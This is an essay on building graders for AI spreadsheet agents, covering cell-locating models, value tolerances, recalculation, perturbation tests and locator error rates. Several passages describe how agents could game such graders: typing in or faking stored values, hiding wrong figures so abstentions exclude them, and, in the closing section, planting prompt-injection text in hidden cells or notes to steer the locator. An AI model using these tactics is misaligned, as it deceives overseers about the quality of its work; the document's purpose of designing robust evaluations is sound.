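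*Q&A on Any Spreadsheet Requires Interpreting Its Grid Structure* (Smoleń, 2026) provides some evidence that the header should have its own field. The study used human labels for which cells were headers to cut spreadsheets into short passages, from which a model answered questions. Treating the main column headers as ordinary values lowered the average answer score, 3.66 on a five-point scale, by 1.40 points. Doing the same to the main row labels lowered it by only 0.13. The test scored answers rather than addresses, but a number is hard to interpret without its column header in either task, so an address may be a guess if the locator can't also point to the header.

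The code that checks these fields has to allow for different table layouts. Some tables put the scenarios down the side and the metrics across the top, so the label may be in the answer's column and the header in its row. A header merged across three columns keeps its text in the first, which may not be the answer's column. A summary line such as "Enterprise value, base case" may have no header, so the header field should be optional. It should hold a list when headers have several levels, such as a year above a scenario.

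The status can take three values:

- **Found** means that exactly one cell fits the record.
- **Ambiguous** means that several cells fit and the record doesn't settle the choice. The reply lists them under candidates and leaves the cell blank.
- **Absent** means that the locator searched the workbook and found no cell that fits.

The second and third are abstentions. Without them, the locator has to name a cell even when the agent never calculated the figure, and it will probably name the closest match it can find. If columns D and E had no headings, the locator should return "ambiguous", with D18 and E18 as candidates. The code shouldn't check both and accept whichever passes, because that would give an agent that failed to label its scenarios two chances to be right.

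### Why the locator must not see the reference value

Suppose the agent had made a mistake and Valuation!D18 held 1,391.0 instead of 1,240.0. Given only the definition, the locator returns D18, and the code correctly fails the workbook. But if the locator is also given the expected value, it may keep looking for a match, and in a large workbook it will almost always find something close.

How often a match turns up by chance is easy to estimate. Take a workbook with 5,000 numeric cells spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000, so that there are as many values between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The expected number within 2% of a reference value, provided the value isn't right at either end of the range, is:

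5,000 × ln(1.02 / 0.98) / ln(10,000) = 5,000 × 0.0400 / 9.21 ≈ 22

So about 22 cells unrelated to enterprise value would pass the value check. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1% reduces the expected number to 1.1, but the chance of at least one match is still about two in three if the values are independent.

Hiding the reference value from the locator reduces false passes. By the same arithmetic, if the locator then picks a wrong cell at random, that cell has a 22 in 5,000 chance of passing, or about 1 in 230.

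Real mistakes aren't random. If the company had only $15 million of debt after subtracting cash, the workbook's equity value would be 1,221.4, and a locator that confused equity value with enterprise value would still pass. Hiding the reference value stops the locator from choosing a cell because it passes, but can't prevent this kind of mistake.

Showing the locator the value makes the code's comparison close to meaningless, because the locator can search for a cell that matches the value and report that one. The same matching could help when labels are unclear, and so prevent some false fails. In the original example, it would lead straight to D18. But Alqurnawi and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the answer isn't enough to find its cell, at least for small models.

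Deleting one field may not keep the number out, because a rubric line, an example in the prompt, or a note from the task's author may contain it. Retries can also leak information about the number, and this is easier to overlook. If the code reports that the value didn't match and requests another cell, the locator can keep trying cells until one passes. The code should retry only when the reply itself is faulty, such as when it names a sheet that doesn't exist.

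Some reference values are public, such as a large company's revenue, and a model may have memorized them from its training data. Leaving such a value out of the prompt doesn't hide it. Masking the workbook's numbers, much as SpreadsheetLLM's third step does, would keep the locator from matching cells to a memorized value, since it would see only that D18 holds a decimal number. But numbers are sometimes the only clue to the unit. If the label in Summary had just said "EV", the 1.2364 beside it would be the best sign that the figure was in billions. I would mask the numbers only for targets whose values a model could plausibly have memorized.

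## Reading the cell and comparing the value

Once the locator returns an address, ordinary code recalculates the workbook, reads the cell, converts its contents to the same form as the reference value and compares the two. A mistake in any of these steps can cause the grader to fail a correct workbook or pass an incorrect one.

### Recalculating the workbook

A script can write any number into a spreadsheet file as a formula's stored result. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of how agents build up reusable procedures, includes a procedure that does this because openpyxl saves formulas without results. The agent works out each formula's answer in Python and inserts it into the file as the stored result. This lets programs that don't calculate formulas read the numbers. But the same procedure could store 1,240.0 beside a formula that gives 900, and a grader that relied on stored results would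 pass it.

Skipping recalculation also favours the worse workbook. If an agent writes live formulas with openpyxl, the grading code finds empty cells, while an agent that types in the numbers passes. Some instructions for agents already recommend typing in the numbers. *SkillSpec* (2026) shows a revised set of instructions for GPT-5.4 on SpreadsheetBench, an older benchmark of questions from Excel forums. Under these instructions, the agent should calculate in Python and write the answer as a plain value, leaving a formula only when nobody needs its result. *HybridCUA* (2026) gives similar advice for LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, and the prompt in *SheetAlign* makes plain values the default unless the task asks for formulas. Following these instructions isn't cheating, but the workbook loses its live formulas.

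The safest engine is the one the workbook's users will have, which is usually Excel. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used Excel to calculate the rewards for training a spreadsheet agent. They rejected LibreOffice because it lacked some functions and handled others slightly differently. They also considered two Python libraries. One supported 483 of 536 Excel functions, and the other couldn't handle array formulas, which work on many cells at once. Both were much slower than Excel on workbooks with many formulas.

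Excel is awkward to run at scale, though. Chi and colleagues needed a separate Windows server with a queue, a time limit for each job and regular restarts when Excel used too much memory. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a study of a commercial agent, also warns that engines can disagree about the same formula, but its own checking loop uses LibreOffice. A reasonable compromise is to recalculate every workbook in LibreOffice, then rerun in Excel any that contain an error or fail a check. A few wrong answers may still pass because LibreOffice calculates them differently, but this should be rare.

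With either engine, the script should force a full recalculation rather than just open the file, because an agent can save a workbook in manual calculation mode, where results don't update by themselves. For valuations with circular formulas, iterative calculation must also be on, so that the engine can repeat the calculation until the numbers settle. In one of the tasks that Poeltl and colleagues describe, for example, the discount rate depends on the value of the company's equity, which depends on the discount rate. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 131 financial spreadsheet tasks, turns on iterative calculation to handle such formulas.

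### Converting what the cell holds

If the cell holds an error such as #REF! or #DIV/0!, the target fails. The code should record this separately from a wrong number, because #NAME? may only mean the grader's engine lacks a function. The code shouldn't rely on the workbook's own error checks. Poeltl and colleagues found dozens of workbooks whose main status flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one, the flag counted cells containing "FAIL", so it missed any check that returned #VALUE!.

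A blank cell should also fail. Some code turns blanks into zeros, which would give an agent credit for a missing answer whenever the reference value is zero.

Agents sometimes store numbers as text, such as "$1,236.4" or "(90.0)", where the parentheses mean a negative. Poeltl and colleagues ignore differences like these, along with thousands separators and a dash for zero. The code can strip the symbols and convert the rest to a number, but it should log the conversion because Excel's SUM function skips text cells in a range. A total that depends on such a cell may be wrong even though the cell passes.

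**Dates.** Excel stores a date as a count of days, so 31 December 2026 is 46,387. A 2% tolerance on that number would accept any date within about two and a half years of the right one. Dates therefore need their own comparison, usually an exact match to the day. Some workbooks count from 1904 instead of 1900, which shifts every stored date by 1,462 days, so the code has to read that setting first.

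**Percentages.** Excel stores 9% as 0.09, but an agent may type 9 under a heading that says "%". Poeltl and colleagues accept either form in an answer. Kundurthy and colleagues list a 5% interest spread entered as 5.0 among the common causes of wrong results, because formulas that use the cell then calculate with 500%. These positions are compatible because 9 under a "%" heading is readable as an answer, while 5.0 is a bad input to formulas that expect 0.05. The code should use the heading and the cell's number format to decide which form the value is in, since 0.5 could mean 50% or half a percent.

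**Signs.** For costs and other outflows, Poeltl and colleagues accept an answer that differs only in sign. For net figures, balances and differences, the sign is part of the answer because it distinguishes a profit of 40 from a loss of 40. The code can follow the same rule by comparing absolute values only when the target record marks the figure as an outflow. If the grader also checks a total further down, it will still catch an agent that adds a cost instead of subtracting it.

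**Units.** Poeltl and colleagues never accept thousands in place of millions. A grader that lets agents choose their own scale has to convert the value instead. If the label beside Summary!B4 is "EV (USD bn)", the code multiplies the value by 1,000 to get millions. Sometimes the unit appears only in a heading at the top of the sheet, so the locator's reply could usefully include a field for the address of the cell that states it. If the workbook doesn't state a unit, the code can assume the one in the brief.

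The code shouldn't try one scale after another until a value matches. That would give irrelevant cells more chances to match, and would pass an agent that labelled a figure in billions as millions. Excel can also store 1,236,400,000 and display it as 1,236.4, because each comma at the end of a number format divides the displayed figure by 1,000. The code has to check for those commas before it converts anything.

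### A comparator used in training

The comparator built for Spreadsheet-RL is a compact set of such rules. As described in SheetAlign, which uses it for its own evaluation, it works as follows:

- It rounds numbers, and text that contains numbers, to two decimal places.
- It converts dates to Excel's day counts and times to hours and minutes.
- It treats empty text and missing values as the same.
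- It compares formula cells by their recalculated results.
- It passes a workbook only if every target cell matches.

Chi and colleagues, who took the rules from SpreadsheetBench, add that the comparator rounds dates to the nearest day. It also fails a cell if, after conversion, its value differs in type from the reference value, for example if it is a word instead of a number.

Rounding every value to two decimals works well for amounts in dollars and cents but poorly for financial models in general. Discount rates of 8.6% and 9.4% are stored as 0.086 and 0.094, which both round to 0.09, so the comparator would treat them as equal. But 1,236.404 and 1,236.406 would fail to match because they round to different numbers, even though the difference is too small to matter. Whether an answer passes can therefore depend on the unit the agent chose.

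### Setting the tolerance

An explicit tolerance avoids this problem. The basic value check, |*v* − *r*| ≤ *t*, uses an absolute tolerance, which allows a fixed difference *t* between the converted value *v* and the reference value *r*. A relative tolerance *p* allows a fraction of the reference value instead:

|*v* − *r*| ≤ *p* × |*r*|

Relative tolerances work well for large figures but badly near zero. With a tolerance of 2%, a reference value of 0.3 allows a difference of only 0.006, and a reference value of zero allows none. Computer arithmetic can leave a remainder such as 0.0000001 where the exact answer is zero, so a correct cell could fail. The usual solution is to combine the two and use whichever allows more:

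|*v* − *r*| ≤ max(*t*, *p* × |*r*|)

The absolute tolerance *t* should be the smallest difference a reader would care about. For figures in millions shown to one decimal place, 0.05 is sensible. With the relative tolerance *p* at 2%, the absolute tolerance applies to reference values below 2.5 and the relative tolerance applies to larger ones.

For rates, the author has to specify whether the tolerance is in percent or percentage points. A tolerance of 2 percent on a 9% discount rate allows 8.82% to 9.18%, while a tolerance of 2 percentage points allows 7% to 11%. Kundurthy and colleagues use percentage points for investment returns, so one of their criteria accepts any value within 0.5 points of 27.9%.

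Benchmarks differ a lot in how strict they are. Poeltl and colleagues accept an answer that rounds correctly at the required precision or is within one part in a million, while many criteria in BLUEFIN allow 2%. The strict rule is fair when the brief settles every assumption and convention. If competent modellers could reasonably differ on, say, how to count days, the tolerance has to be wide enough to cover the resulting difference.

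Too wide a tolerance lets real mistakes through. In an example from Poeltl and colleagues, the task asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's NPV function gives the value 201 days earlier. At a discount rate of 9%, forgetting to adjust for this makes the answer about 4.6% too low, which fails at a tolerance of 2% but passes at 5%. A task author can make likely mistakes in the reference workbook, see how much each changes the result, and set the tolerance below the smallest change that should fail.

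### The four candidate cells

The target in the running example is a base-case enterprise value of $1,240.0 million, with a tolerance of 2%, or 24.8. The agent's valuation is correct. The result depends on which cell the code reads and whether it converts the unit:

| Cell and reading | Number compared | Difference from 1,240.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation!D18, base case | 1,236.4 | 3.6 (0.3%) | Pass |
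| Valuation!E18, bull case | 1,391.0 | 151.0 (12.2%) | Fail |
| Summary!B4, not converted | 1.2364 | 1,238.8 (99.9%) | Fail |
| Summary!B4, converted from billions | 1,236.4 | 3.6 (0.3%) | Pass |
| Old!F9, earlier draft | 1,310.2 | 70.2 (5.7%) | Fail |

All three fails are false fails. The locator causes two by choosing the bull case or the old draft, and the code causes the third by leaving out the conversion.

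To tell these cases apart, the code should save the cell's address, its original contents, any conversion and the final difference. Some causes are then easy to spot. For instance, if the reference value is about 1,000 times the number in the cell, the unit is the first thing to check.

### Tracing the formula back to its inputs

The value check gives the same result whether the workbook calculated 1,236.4 or the agent typed it in. The agent may have calculated the number elsewhere and pasted it in, or may have placed it deliberately for the locator to find. Poeltl and colleagues fail a typed-in number even when it is correct, because nobody can verify where it came from. They make an exception for text answers such as "Yes".

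A precedent check can catch this. The code reads the formula in the located cell, lists the cells it uses, and does the same for each of them until it reaches cells without formulas. For Valuation!D18, the trace might run through the discounted cash flows and the sales forecast to the growth rate and discount rate on an inputs sheet. The cell passes if it holds a formula and the trace reaches the inputs the author listed. The check is fair only if the brief asked for live formulas.

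The list should name specific inputs, because a formula can depend on some of them and ignore others. Yen and colleagues give an example in which rates of 1% and 2% are written into a formula instead of their own cells. If an agent does the same with the discount rate, the trace still reaches the sales forecast, but changing the discount rate on the inputs sheet has no effect on the valuation.

Tracing a formula's precedents can miss some dependencies. Excel's INDIRECT and OFFSET functions work out which cell to use during the calculation, so code that only reads the formula can miss that cell. A trace can also include dependencies that don't affect the result. For example, the formula "1,240 plus zero times the discount rate" passes the precedent check because it refers to the discount rate, but it always gives 1,240.

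BLUEFIN reports a more ordinary failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to add a merger analysis to an existing workbook in which the user can choose which company is the buyer. It linked one company's earnings to a fixed input cell instead of the columns that change with the user's choice, so the number was right only for the current buyer. A precedent check would probably pass the formula, because it does lead to an input.

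### Changing an input

A perturbation check changes an input, recalculates the workbook and tests whether the output moves to the right new value. BLUEFIN has 468 criteria of this kind. One concerns a valuation of the video game company Take-Two Interactive, where one method gives a share price of $218.75 in the base case. When the scenario is switched from Base to Bull, the price should be within 2% of $255.11. If $218.75 had been typed in instead of calculated, it would not change and the workbook would fail the check.

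In BLUEFIN, a judge does the test. It reads the output, changes the input, recalculates, reads the output again and then restores the original input. It also judges the formula-correctness criteria, which ask whether a formula implements the right calculation, such as whether a loan's interest rate respects its minimum. Kundurthy and colleagues report pass rates for five leading models from spring 2026 on 75 tasks that involve changing an existing workbook:

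| Type of criterion | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Formula correctness | 50–68% |
| Output within tolerance | 20–48% |
| Correct output after an input changes | 15–37% |

Kundurthy and colleagues blame the low perturbation scores on typed-in intermediate values, formulas overwritten with constants, and circular calculations that never settle. But the published criteria usually require the new output to be correct, not just different from the old one. A workbook with the wrong base-case value will therefore usually fail again after the perturbation, even if every formula is live. The drop from the second row to the third is probably a better guide to how many models are rigid than the larger drop from the first.

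Correct answers don't guarantee a flexible spreadsheet model. In the MBABench-2.0 task with 130 questions, only Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all of them correctly. Poeltl and colleagues report that the spreadsheet model it built still breaks when key inputs change substantially, such as when revenue is halved or the valuation date moves by a year.

#### Running the test in code

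Code can run the same test if a locator finds both the input and the output. Suppose the reference model divides next year's cash flow, $86.8 million, by the discount rate minus a growth rate of 2%. At a discount rate of 9%, enterprise value is 86.8 / 0.07 = 1,240.0. At 10%, it is 86.8 / 0.08 = 1,085.0. The test then runs as follows:

1. Make a copy of the agent's workbook, recalculate it and read the output, 1,236.4.
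2. Confirm that the located input cell holds a typed-in 9%, as the brief specified.
3. Change it to 10%, recalculate and read the output again.
4. Compare the new output with 1,085.0, using the same 2% tolerance.
5. Delete the copy, so that the change can't affect any other check.

If the agent's model uses the same method with a cash flow of $86.548 million, the new output is 1,081.9 and passes. If the agent typed in the enterprise value, the output stays at 1,236.4, which is 14% too high.

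The change has to move the reference value by more than the two tolerances combined, so that no typed-in number can pass both the original check and the new one. Here the value moves by 155.0, and the tolerances add up to 46.5. Raising the discount rate to only 9.1% would move it by about 17, so a typed-in number could pass both checks.

The code can compare proportional changes to test flexibility separately from accuracy. The reference value falls by 12.5%. If the value in an agent's model falls from 1,391.0 to 1,217.1, it also falls by 12.5%, so the model responds correctly even though both values are wrong. Functions that produce random numbers can change an output even when the inputs stay the same, so the code should first recalculate an unchanged copy twice and confirm that the results agree.

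The main drawback is that the locator now has to find two cells. If it finds each one correctly 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it finds both only about 90% of the time. A common mistake is to pick a cell that only displays the discount rate through a link to the inputs sheet. Overwriting that cell may not change the valuation, so a good model would fail. Step 2 is meant to prevent this. If the cell holds a formula, the code should follow the link back to the original input, and if the value isn't 9%, it should report that it couldn't run the test. The code also has to write the new rate in the same form as the old one, replacing 0.09 with 0.10 or 9 with 10.

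## Wrong and inconsistent locations

A locator can return the wrong cell, or different cells for the same workbook on different runs. The value check still records an ordinary pass or fail, so the mistake shows only in the log. The grader should therefore save the locator's whole reply along with the address and value it already records.

### Types of mislocation

In the running example, the correct answer cell is Valuation!D18. Its label is in A18, and its header, "Base case", is in D4. The table assumes that the locator's reply includes two extra fields quoting the text of the label and the header.

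| Mistake | Example | What the log shows | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address doesn't exist | Valuations!D18 | A missing sheet, or a blank from outside the used area | Sheet and cell exist |
| Empty or label cell | Valuation!A18 | Text or a blank instead of a number | Cell is numeric |
| Next row or column | Valuation!D19 (net debt) | A quoted label from a different row | Label and header match the sheet and line up with the answer |
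| Wrong period or scenario | Valuation!E18 | The header "Bull case" | Header agrees with the target |
| Stale copy | Old!F9 | The right label and a plausible value | None that is reliable |
| Subtotal taken for the total | Valuation!D15 (forecast years only) | A label such as "Total value", and a later formula that adds more to the cell | None that is reliable |
| Absent figure reported as found | Valuation!D21 (equity value) | A label for a different figure | Label agrees with the target |

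Stale copies and subtotals are hard to catch because their labels often fit the target. Problems like these are common in working files. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested agents on 70 requests that professionals wrote about complete workbooks and data files. In 24 of them, the agent had to work out which sheet, series or record to trust. The traps included a sheet with the wrong year in its name and a summary total that left out a row.

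A locator can also report that a figure is absent when the workbook contains it. In one of Garre and colleagues' tasks, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products and stated that the workbook didn't identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet had that information and showed that only one of the products was ready. When the locator wrongly reports a figure as absent, the code has no address to check. Before accepting such a report, the code should search every sheet for synonyms of the target and have the locator recheck any matches.

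### Checking the address

Ordinary code can catch many of these mistakes before it compares any values:

1. **The address exists.** The sheet name has to match exactly, and the cell has to be inside the used part of the sheet. The code must test this explicitly, because openpyxl returns an empty value for an unused cell such as Valuation!ZZ900 instead of raising an error.
2. **The cell is numeric.** The code should have a number, or a date if the target is one, after the usual conversions. Merged cells need care. As Ravnik and colleagues note, openpyxl reports the value only for the top-left cell of a merged block, so the code should read that cell if the address is anywhere in the block.
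3. **The quotes match the sheet.** The code compares the quoted label and header with the text at the addresses the locator gave for them, ignoring case and spacing. If the locator quotes "Enterprise value (USD m)" from A19, but A19 holds "Less: net debt", it has slipped a row.
4. **The label and header line up with the answer.** The label is normally in the answer's row and the header in its column, apart from the layout exceptions already described.
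5. **The metric, period and scenario agree with the target.** The code looks for one of the target's synonyms in the label, and for the right period and scenario in the header. "FY26", "2026E" and "31/12/2026" may all refer to the same year, so this takes some parsing. If the workbook uses a scenario switch, the code reads the switch instead. An unfamiliar label should raise a flag rather than cause a rejection.

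A failed check usually means the locator made a mistake, so it shouldn't count against the agent. The code can prompt the locator once more, naming the failed check without mentioning any values. A second failure counts as an abstention. But if the label and header pass checks 3 to 5 and the answer cell is empty, the agent left the answer out and should fail.

Some wrong addresses pass all five checks:

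- a stale copy with the same label and header as the live figure
- a subtotal whose label fits the target
- a figure on a different basis, such as an enterprise value that counts leases as debt, when only a footnote explains the difference
- a figure that the agent has crossed out or coloured to show that it no longer applies, if the code reads only text and numbers

Code can flag some of these for review by looking for hidden sheets and names like "Old" or "Draft", checking whether a later formula adds something to the cell, and testing whether the cell's value changes when an input changes. These checks give only clues, because even a correct enterprise value cell feeds into the formula for equity value, and an abandoned sheet can still have live formulas.

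The locator's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it has chosen the right cell. Alqurnawi and colleagues prompted small models to rate their confidence in the cells they chose. With JSON tables, the average rating was 49%, although fewer than 1% of the choices were right. In one setup, Gemma 3 reported 100% confidence and was right 0.6% of the time. Larger models may give more accurate ratings, but a builder should test this before relying on them.

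### When retrieval gets harder

No published study seems to count how often a locator makes these mistakes. The nearest evidence on financial files is FinSheet-Bench, in which Ravnik and colleagues gave each of ten model configurations about 500 questions on 24 investment-fund spreadsheets. The models read the sheets as comma-separated text, without row numbers or column letters, and replied with answers instead of cell addresses.

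| Type of question | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Listing items | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| Filtering | 70.9% | 84.1% |
| Totals, averages and similar | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Sorting | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| Complex calculations, such as medians of ratios | 19.6% | 33.3% |

A target should therefore be a figure that the workbook already displays, so that the locator can recognise it without calculating anything. For such figures, the lookup score may understate accuracy, because it includes questions such as how many funds there are, which even the top models got right only 83% of the time. When the question was a named company's enterprise value at purchase, four of the top five models were always right. But each company has its own row in those sheets, while an agent's valuation may have several cells that look like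 the answer.

Accuracy by file ranged from 86.2% on the easiest to 48.6% on the largest, which has 152 companies in eight funds. On the largest file, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 82%, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking both scored 55%. Across all the files, the best three models lost about 0.23 percentage points of accuracy for every extra 1,000 characters, but length explained only 30% of the variation.

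Layout may matter just as much. Two versions of one spreadsheet had about 59 companies each, yet the models averaged 55.2% on one and 86.2% on the other. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that removing the fund column made the first version harder, but their appendix lists the same change for the second. Each file had only 21 questions, so the mix of questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the models also scored lower on a file with 34 companies (56.8%) than on one with 114 (70.7%), so it is worth testing a locator on small workbooks with awkward layouts as well as on large ones.

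Newer models still miss evidence in whole workbooks. The best model in *GDP.xlsx*, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts. A judge grades each written answer against about 11 criteria, and the answer has to meet all of them, so the pass rate is not a retrieval rate. But Garre and colleagues examined four failures in detail, and in each one the agent had missed evidence that was in the file. When asked where to find a power cabinet, Gemini 3.8 Flash named a real cabinet from a list, but the right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto another sheet. A locator that sees only cell text would also miss it.

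Studies of individual cells also find many errors. *TraceBack* (2026) tests a system that divides the search among several agents. On one set of tables, 74% of the cells it cited were correct, and it found 67% of the cells it should have cited, compared with 43% and 54% for the best competing method. *WildTableBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests the reverse task by giving models a picture of a table and asking for the value at an address such as G11. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 71.4%, and models did worse on cells further down or across. Some of the pictures were scans or photographs, so a clean screenshot should be easier, but a locator that uses screenshots should still get its addresses from text.

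### Variation between runs

The same call can return a different address even at a temperature of zero. Temperature controls the randomness in the model's choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. But servers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the output for one request can depend on the others in its batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks.

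This variation can sometimes be avoided. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, got repeatable results from a small Llama model on their own machines by leaving out the usual speed optimisations. In *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, three of four locally run models showed no variation at temperature zero, but a hosted model still varied. The study also used agent software that didn't let the researchers set the temperature for two hosted models.

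Atil and colleagues ran five hosted models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. The models' wording varied more than their answers. On one set of logic questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times for 99.6% of questions, but its full reply was identical for only 36.8%. On college mathematics, it gave consistent answers to only half the questions. Longer outputs tended to vary more. A cell address is short, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before giving one, so the cell it chooses could still vary between runs.

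To measure this, a builder should compare addresses and value-check results between runs, not the full text of the replies. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise recommends comparing task outcomes unless the exact text matters.

More recently, Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judge models ten times on the same material at temperature zero. On tests that compared two answers, two runs disagreed on as few as 0.13% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The disagreements were concentrated in a few items. In a pilot with 50 comparisons, the judge gave the same verdict every time on 40, and on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. A locator may well behave the same way, giving stable answers for clearly labelled figures and unstable ones where two cells look plausible.

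Some replies are unusable. In another of Ayyagari's pilots, code couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of one judge's replies, because the model kept writing until it reached the length limit. Forcing the model to fill in a fixed format almost eliminated the problem. Several providers offer this feature, and a locator should use it.

### Calling the locator several times

A common remedy for unstable answers is to make several calls and take the majority. If each call has an 8% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least three of five calls are wrong is:

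10 × 0.08³ × 0.92² + 5 × 0.08⁴ × 0.92 + 0.08⁵ ≈ 0.0045

So the majority is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. The figure may be lower, because a wrong cell gets a majority only if three calls choose it. The grader can stop as soon as three calls agree, which gives the same result with about 3.3 calls on average.

Errors can't be assumed to be independent across calls, because a workbook with two columns that both look like the base case is equally ambiguous on every call. The table compares four locators that are each wrong on 8% of calls overall, under the assumption that wrong calls on the same target all choose the same cell.

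| Where the errors occur | Wrong after a majority vote of five | Wrong if all five must agree | Abstentions if all five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every target, 8% of the time | 0.5% | Under 0.01% | 34% |
| On 16% of targets, half the time | 8% | 0.5% | 15% |
| On 10% of targets, 80% of the time | 9.4% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| On 8% of targets, every time | 8% | 8% | 0% |

Voting helps only on targets where the locator is right more than half the time, and it makes the result slightly worse where the locator is usually wrong. Requiring all five calls to return the same cell turns many of the errors into abstentions, but it can't detect a mistake that the locator makes every time.

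Models used as judges are also more consistent on some questions than on others. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, at the default temperature. Each model gave the same verdict every time on around 30% of the questions, but on 28% it departed from its majority verdict more than a fifth of the time. On average, it took 11 votes to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-vote verdict. A majority vote gives only the model's usual answer, which may be wrong. Lu and colleagues found that 2.2% of their judge's scores still changed when they repeated its five-vote process.

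A second model from another developer is more likely to expose a consistent mistake than more calls to the first model. Ayyagari tested 15 expected rankings, each between two models. Twelve held up every time the main judge was rerun, but only eight did with every judge. Changing the order of the sheets, or giving the model search tools instead of a full dump, might also make the calls fail in different ways.

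#### Addresses that show the same figure

Before counting votes, the code should combine addresses that lead to the same figure. Suppose two calls return Valuation!D18, two return Summary!B4 and one returns Old!F9. No address has a majority, but B4 is only a link to D18, so four of the five calls found the right figure.

Two addresses agree if one cell's formula only refers directly to the other cell or rescales it, and the values match once they are in the same unit. The code can follow several such links back to the cell that does the calculation. If a formula does anything more, such as subtracting debt, it produces a different figure, and the votes for the two cells should stay separate.

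Matching values are not enough reason to combine two cells into one answer. If the agent hasn't yet entered separate assumptions for the bull case, the base and bull columns may both show 1,236.4. Combining the two cells would then hide a real disagreement about which column holds the answer.

### When the locator abstains

The grader needs a rule for targets without a usable address. The choice affects what agents gain from making their figures easy or hard to find:

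| Policy | Effect on a correct figure | Incentive for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a fail | A false fail | Label figures clearly, perhaps in whatever style suits this locator |
| Leave it out of the score | No credit and no penalty | Hide figures that are probably wrong |
| Send it to a person | Credit, if the person finds it | Little reason to hide anything, provided that missing figures fail |

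Excluding abstentions from the score rewards an agent for making its wrong figures hard to find, as GAUGE's dropped checks do. An agent that gets six of ten figures right should score 60%, but if the grader can't find the four wrong ones, it scores six out of six. GAUGE's results show how much excluding failures can change a ranking, although the failures there were whole workbooks, not single figures. Doubao 2.1-pro delivered a valid workbook for only 25% of its tasks. It ranked 8th of 24 agents when Lu and colleagues averaged only the completed tasks, and 22nd when they scored missing workbooks as zero.

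Human review avoids most of these problems, but the work grows with the number of workbooks. If the locator abstains on 5% of targets and each workbook has 30 targets, a person has to settle an average of 1.5 per workbook. That's manageable for a benchmark, but in training, 64 attempts at a single task would need about 96 decisions.

A sensible compromise is to let the policy depend on why the locator abstained. The agent should fail if the locator reports that the figure is absent and a text search also finds nothing, or if the brief asked for clear labels and the agent left two columns unlabelled. If the calls disagree or the address keeps failing its checks, the locator may be at fault, so a person should decide. When human review isn't practical in training, failing the target is usually safer than excluding it, because the agent can respond by labelling its work better. Benchmarks should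 report how often the locator abstains on each agent's work, since a high rate could mean that the agent hides figures or that the locator can't read its layouts.

### How location errors change the score

Suppose the locator finds the right cell with probability *L*, a proportion *p* of the agent's figures are correct, and a wrong cell passes by chance with probability *f*. If location errors are equally likely for correct and incorrect figures, the observed pass rate is:

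*L* × *p* + (1 − *L*) × *f*

If 95% of locations are correct, the true pass rate is 60% and a wrong cell has a 2% chance of passing, the measured pass rate is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.571, or 57.1%. The 2% is higher than the earlier estimate of 1 in 230 for a random cell because a locator tends to choose figures related to the target, which are more likely to have similar values.

An error of 2.9 points may not matter if it affects every agent equally, and a builder who knows the error rates can correct for it. Comparisons between agents are distorted more when the locator handles some agents' layouts better than others. If two agents both have a true pass rate of 60%, but the locator finds 98% of one agent's figures and 85% of the other's, their observed scores are 58.8% and 51.3%. This gap could be mistaken for a difference in financial skill, although it comes entirely from layout.

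Errors add up when a workbook has to pass every check, as in the earlier calculation for 130 questions. If a workbook has 30 figures and the locator finds each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, it would find every figure in only 21% (0.95³⁰) of flawless workbooks. Raising that to 90% would require the locator to be right about 99.65% of the time. In training, an agent that builds a flawless workbook in 10% of its attempts would earn the reward in only about 2% of attempts, near the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted. Partial credit for each correct figure reduces the problem, since a flawless workbook would then score about 95% on average.

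## Text in the workbook that steers the locator

The graded agent writes nearly everything the locator reads, including labels, headers, sheet names, notes, comments and hidden content, so it can influence the search on purpose or by accident.

### Instructions and misleading labels

Someone could write text in a workbook that is addressed to the model and meant to override the grader's instructions. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The text could be in a note, a comment or a cell far from the tables, with instructions for the locator to return a particular cell or to report that the figure is absent.

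Other text makes a cell look like the answer without containing any commands, so a filter that looks for commands will miss it. For example, a typed-in number might have a clearer label than the cell that calculates enterprise value, or sit on a sheet whose name suggests final results. An honest but careless agent can produce the same workbook by leaving an old summary sheet in the file, so the label alone doesn't show that the agent meant to mislead.

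Either kind of text can be where a person using Excel wouldn't see it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested seven common tools that extract text from spreadsheets. All seven extracted some content that Excel doesn't show by default, such as hidden sheets, hidden rows or the names attached to cells. The openpyxl library extracted four kinds of such content.

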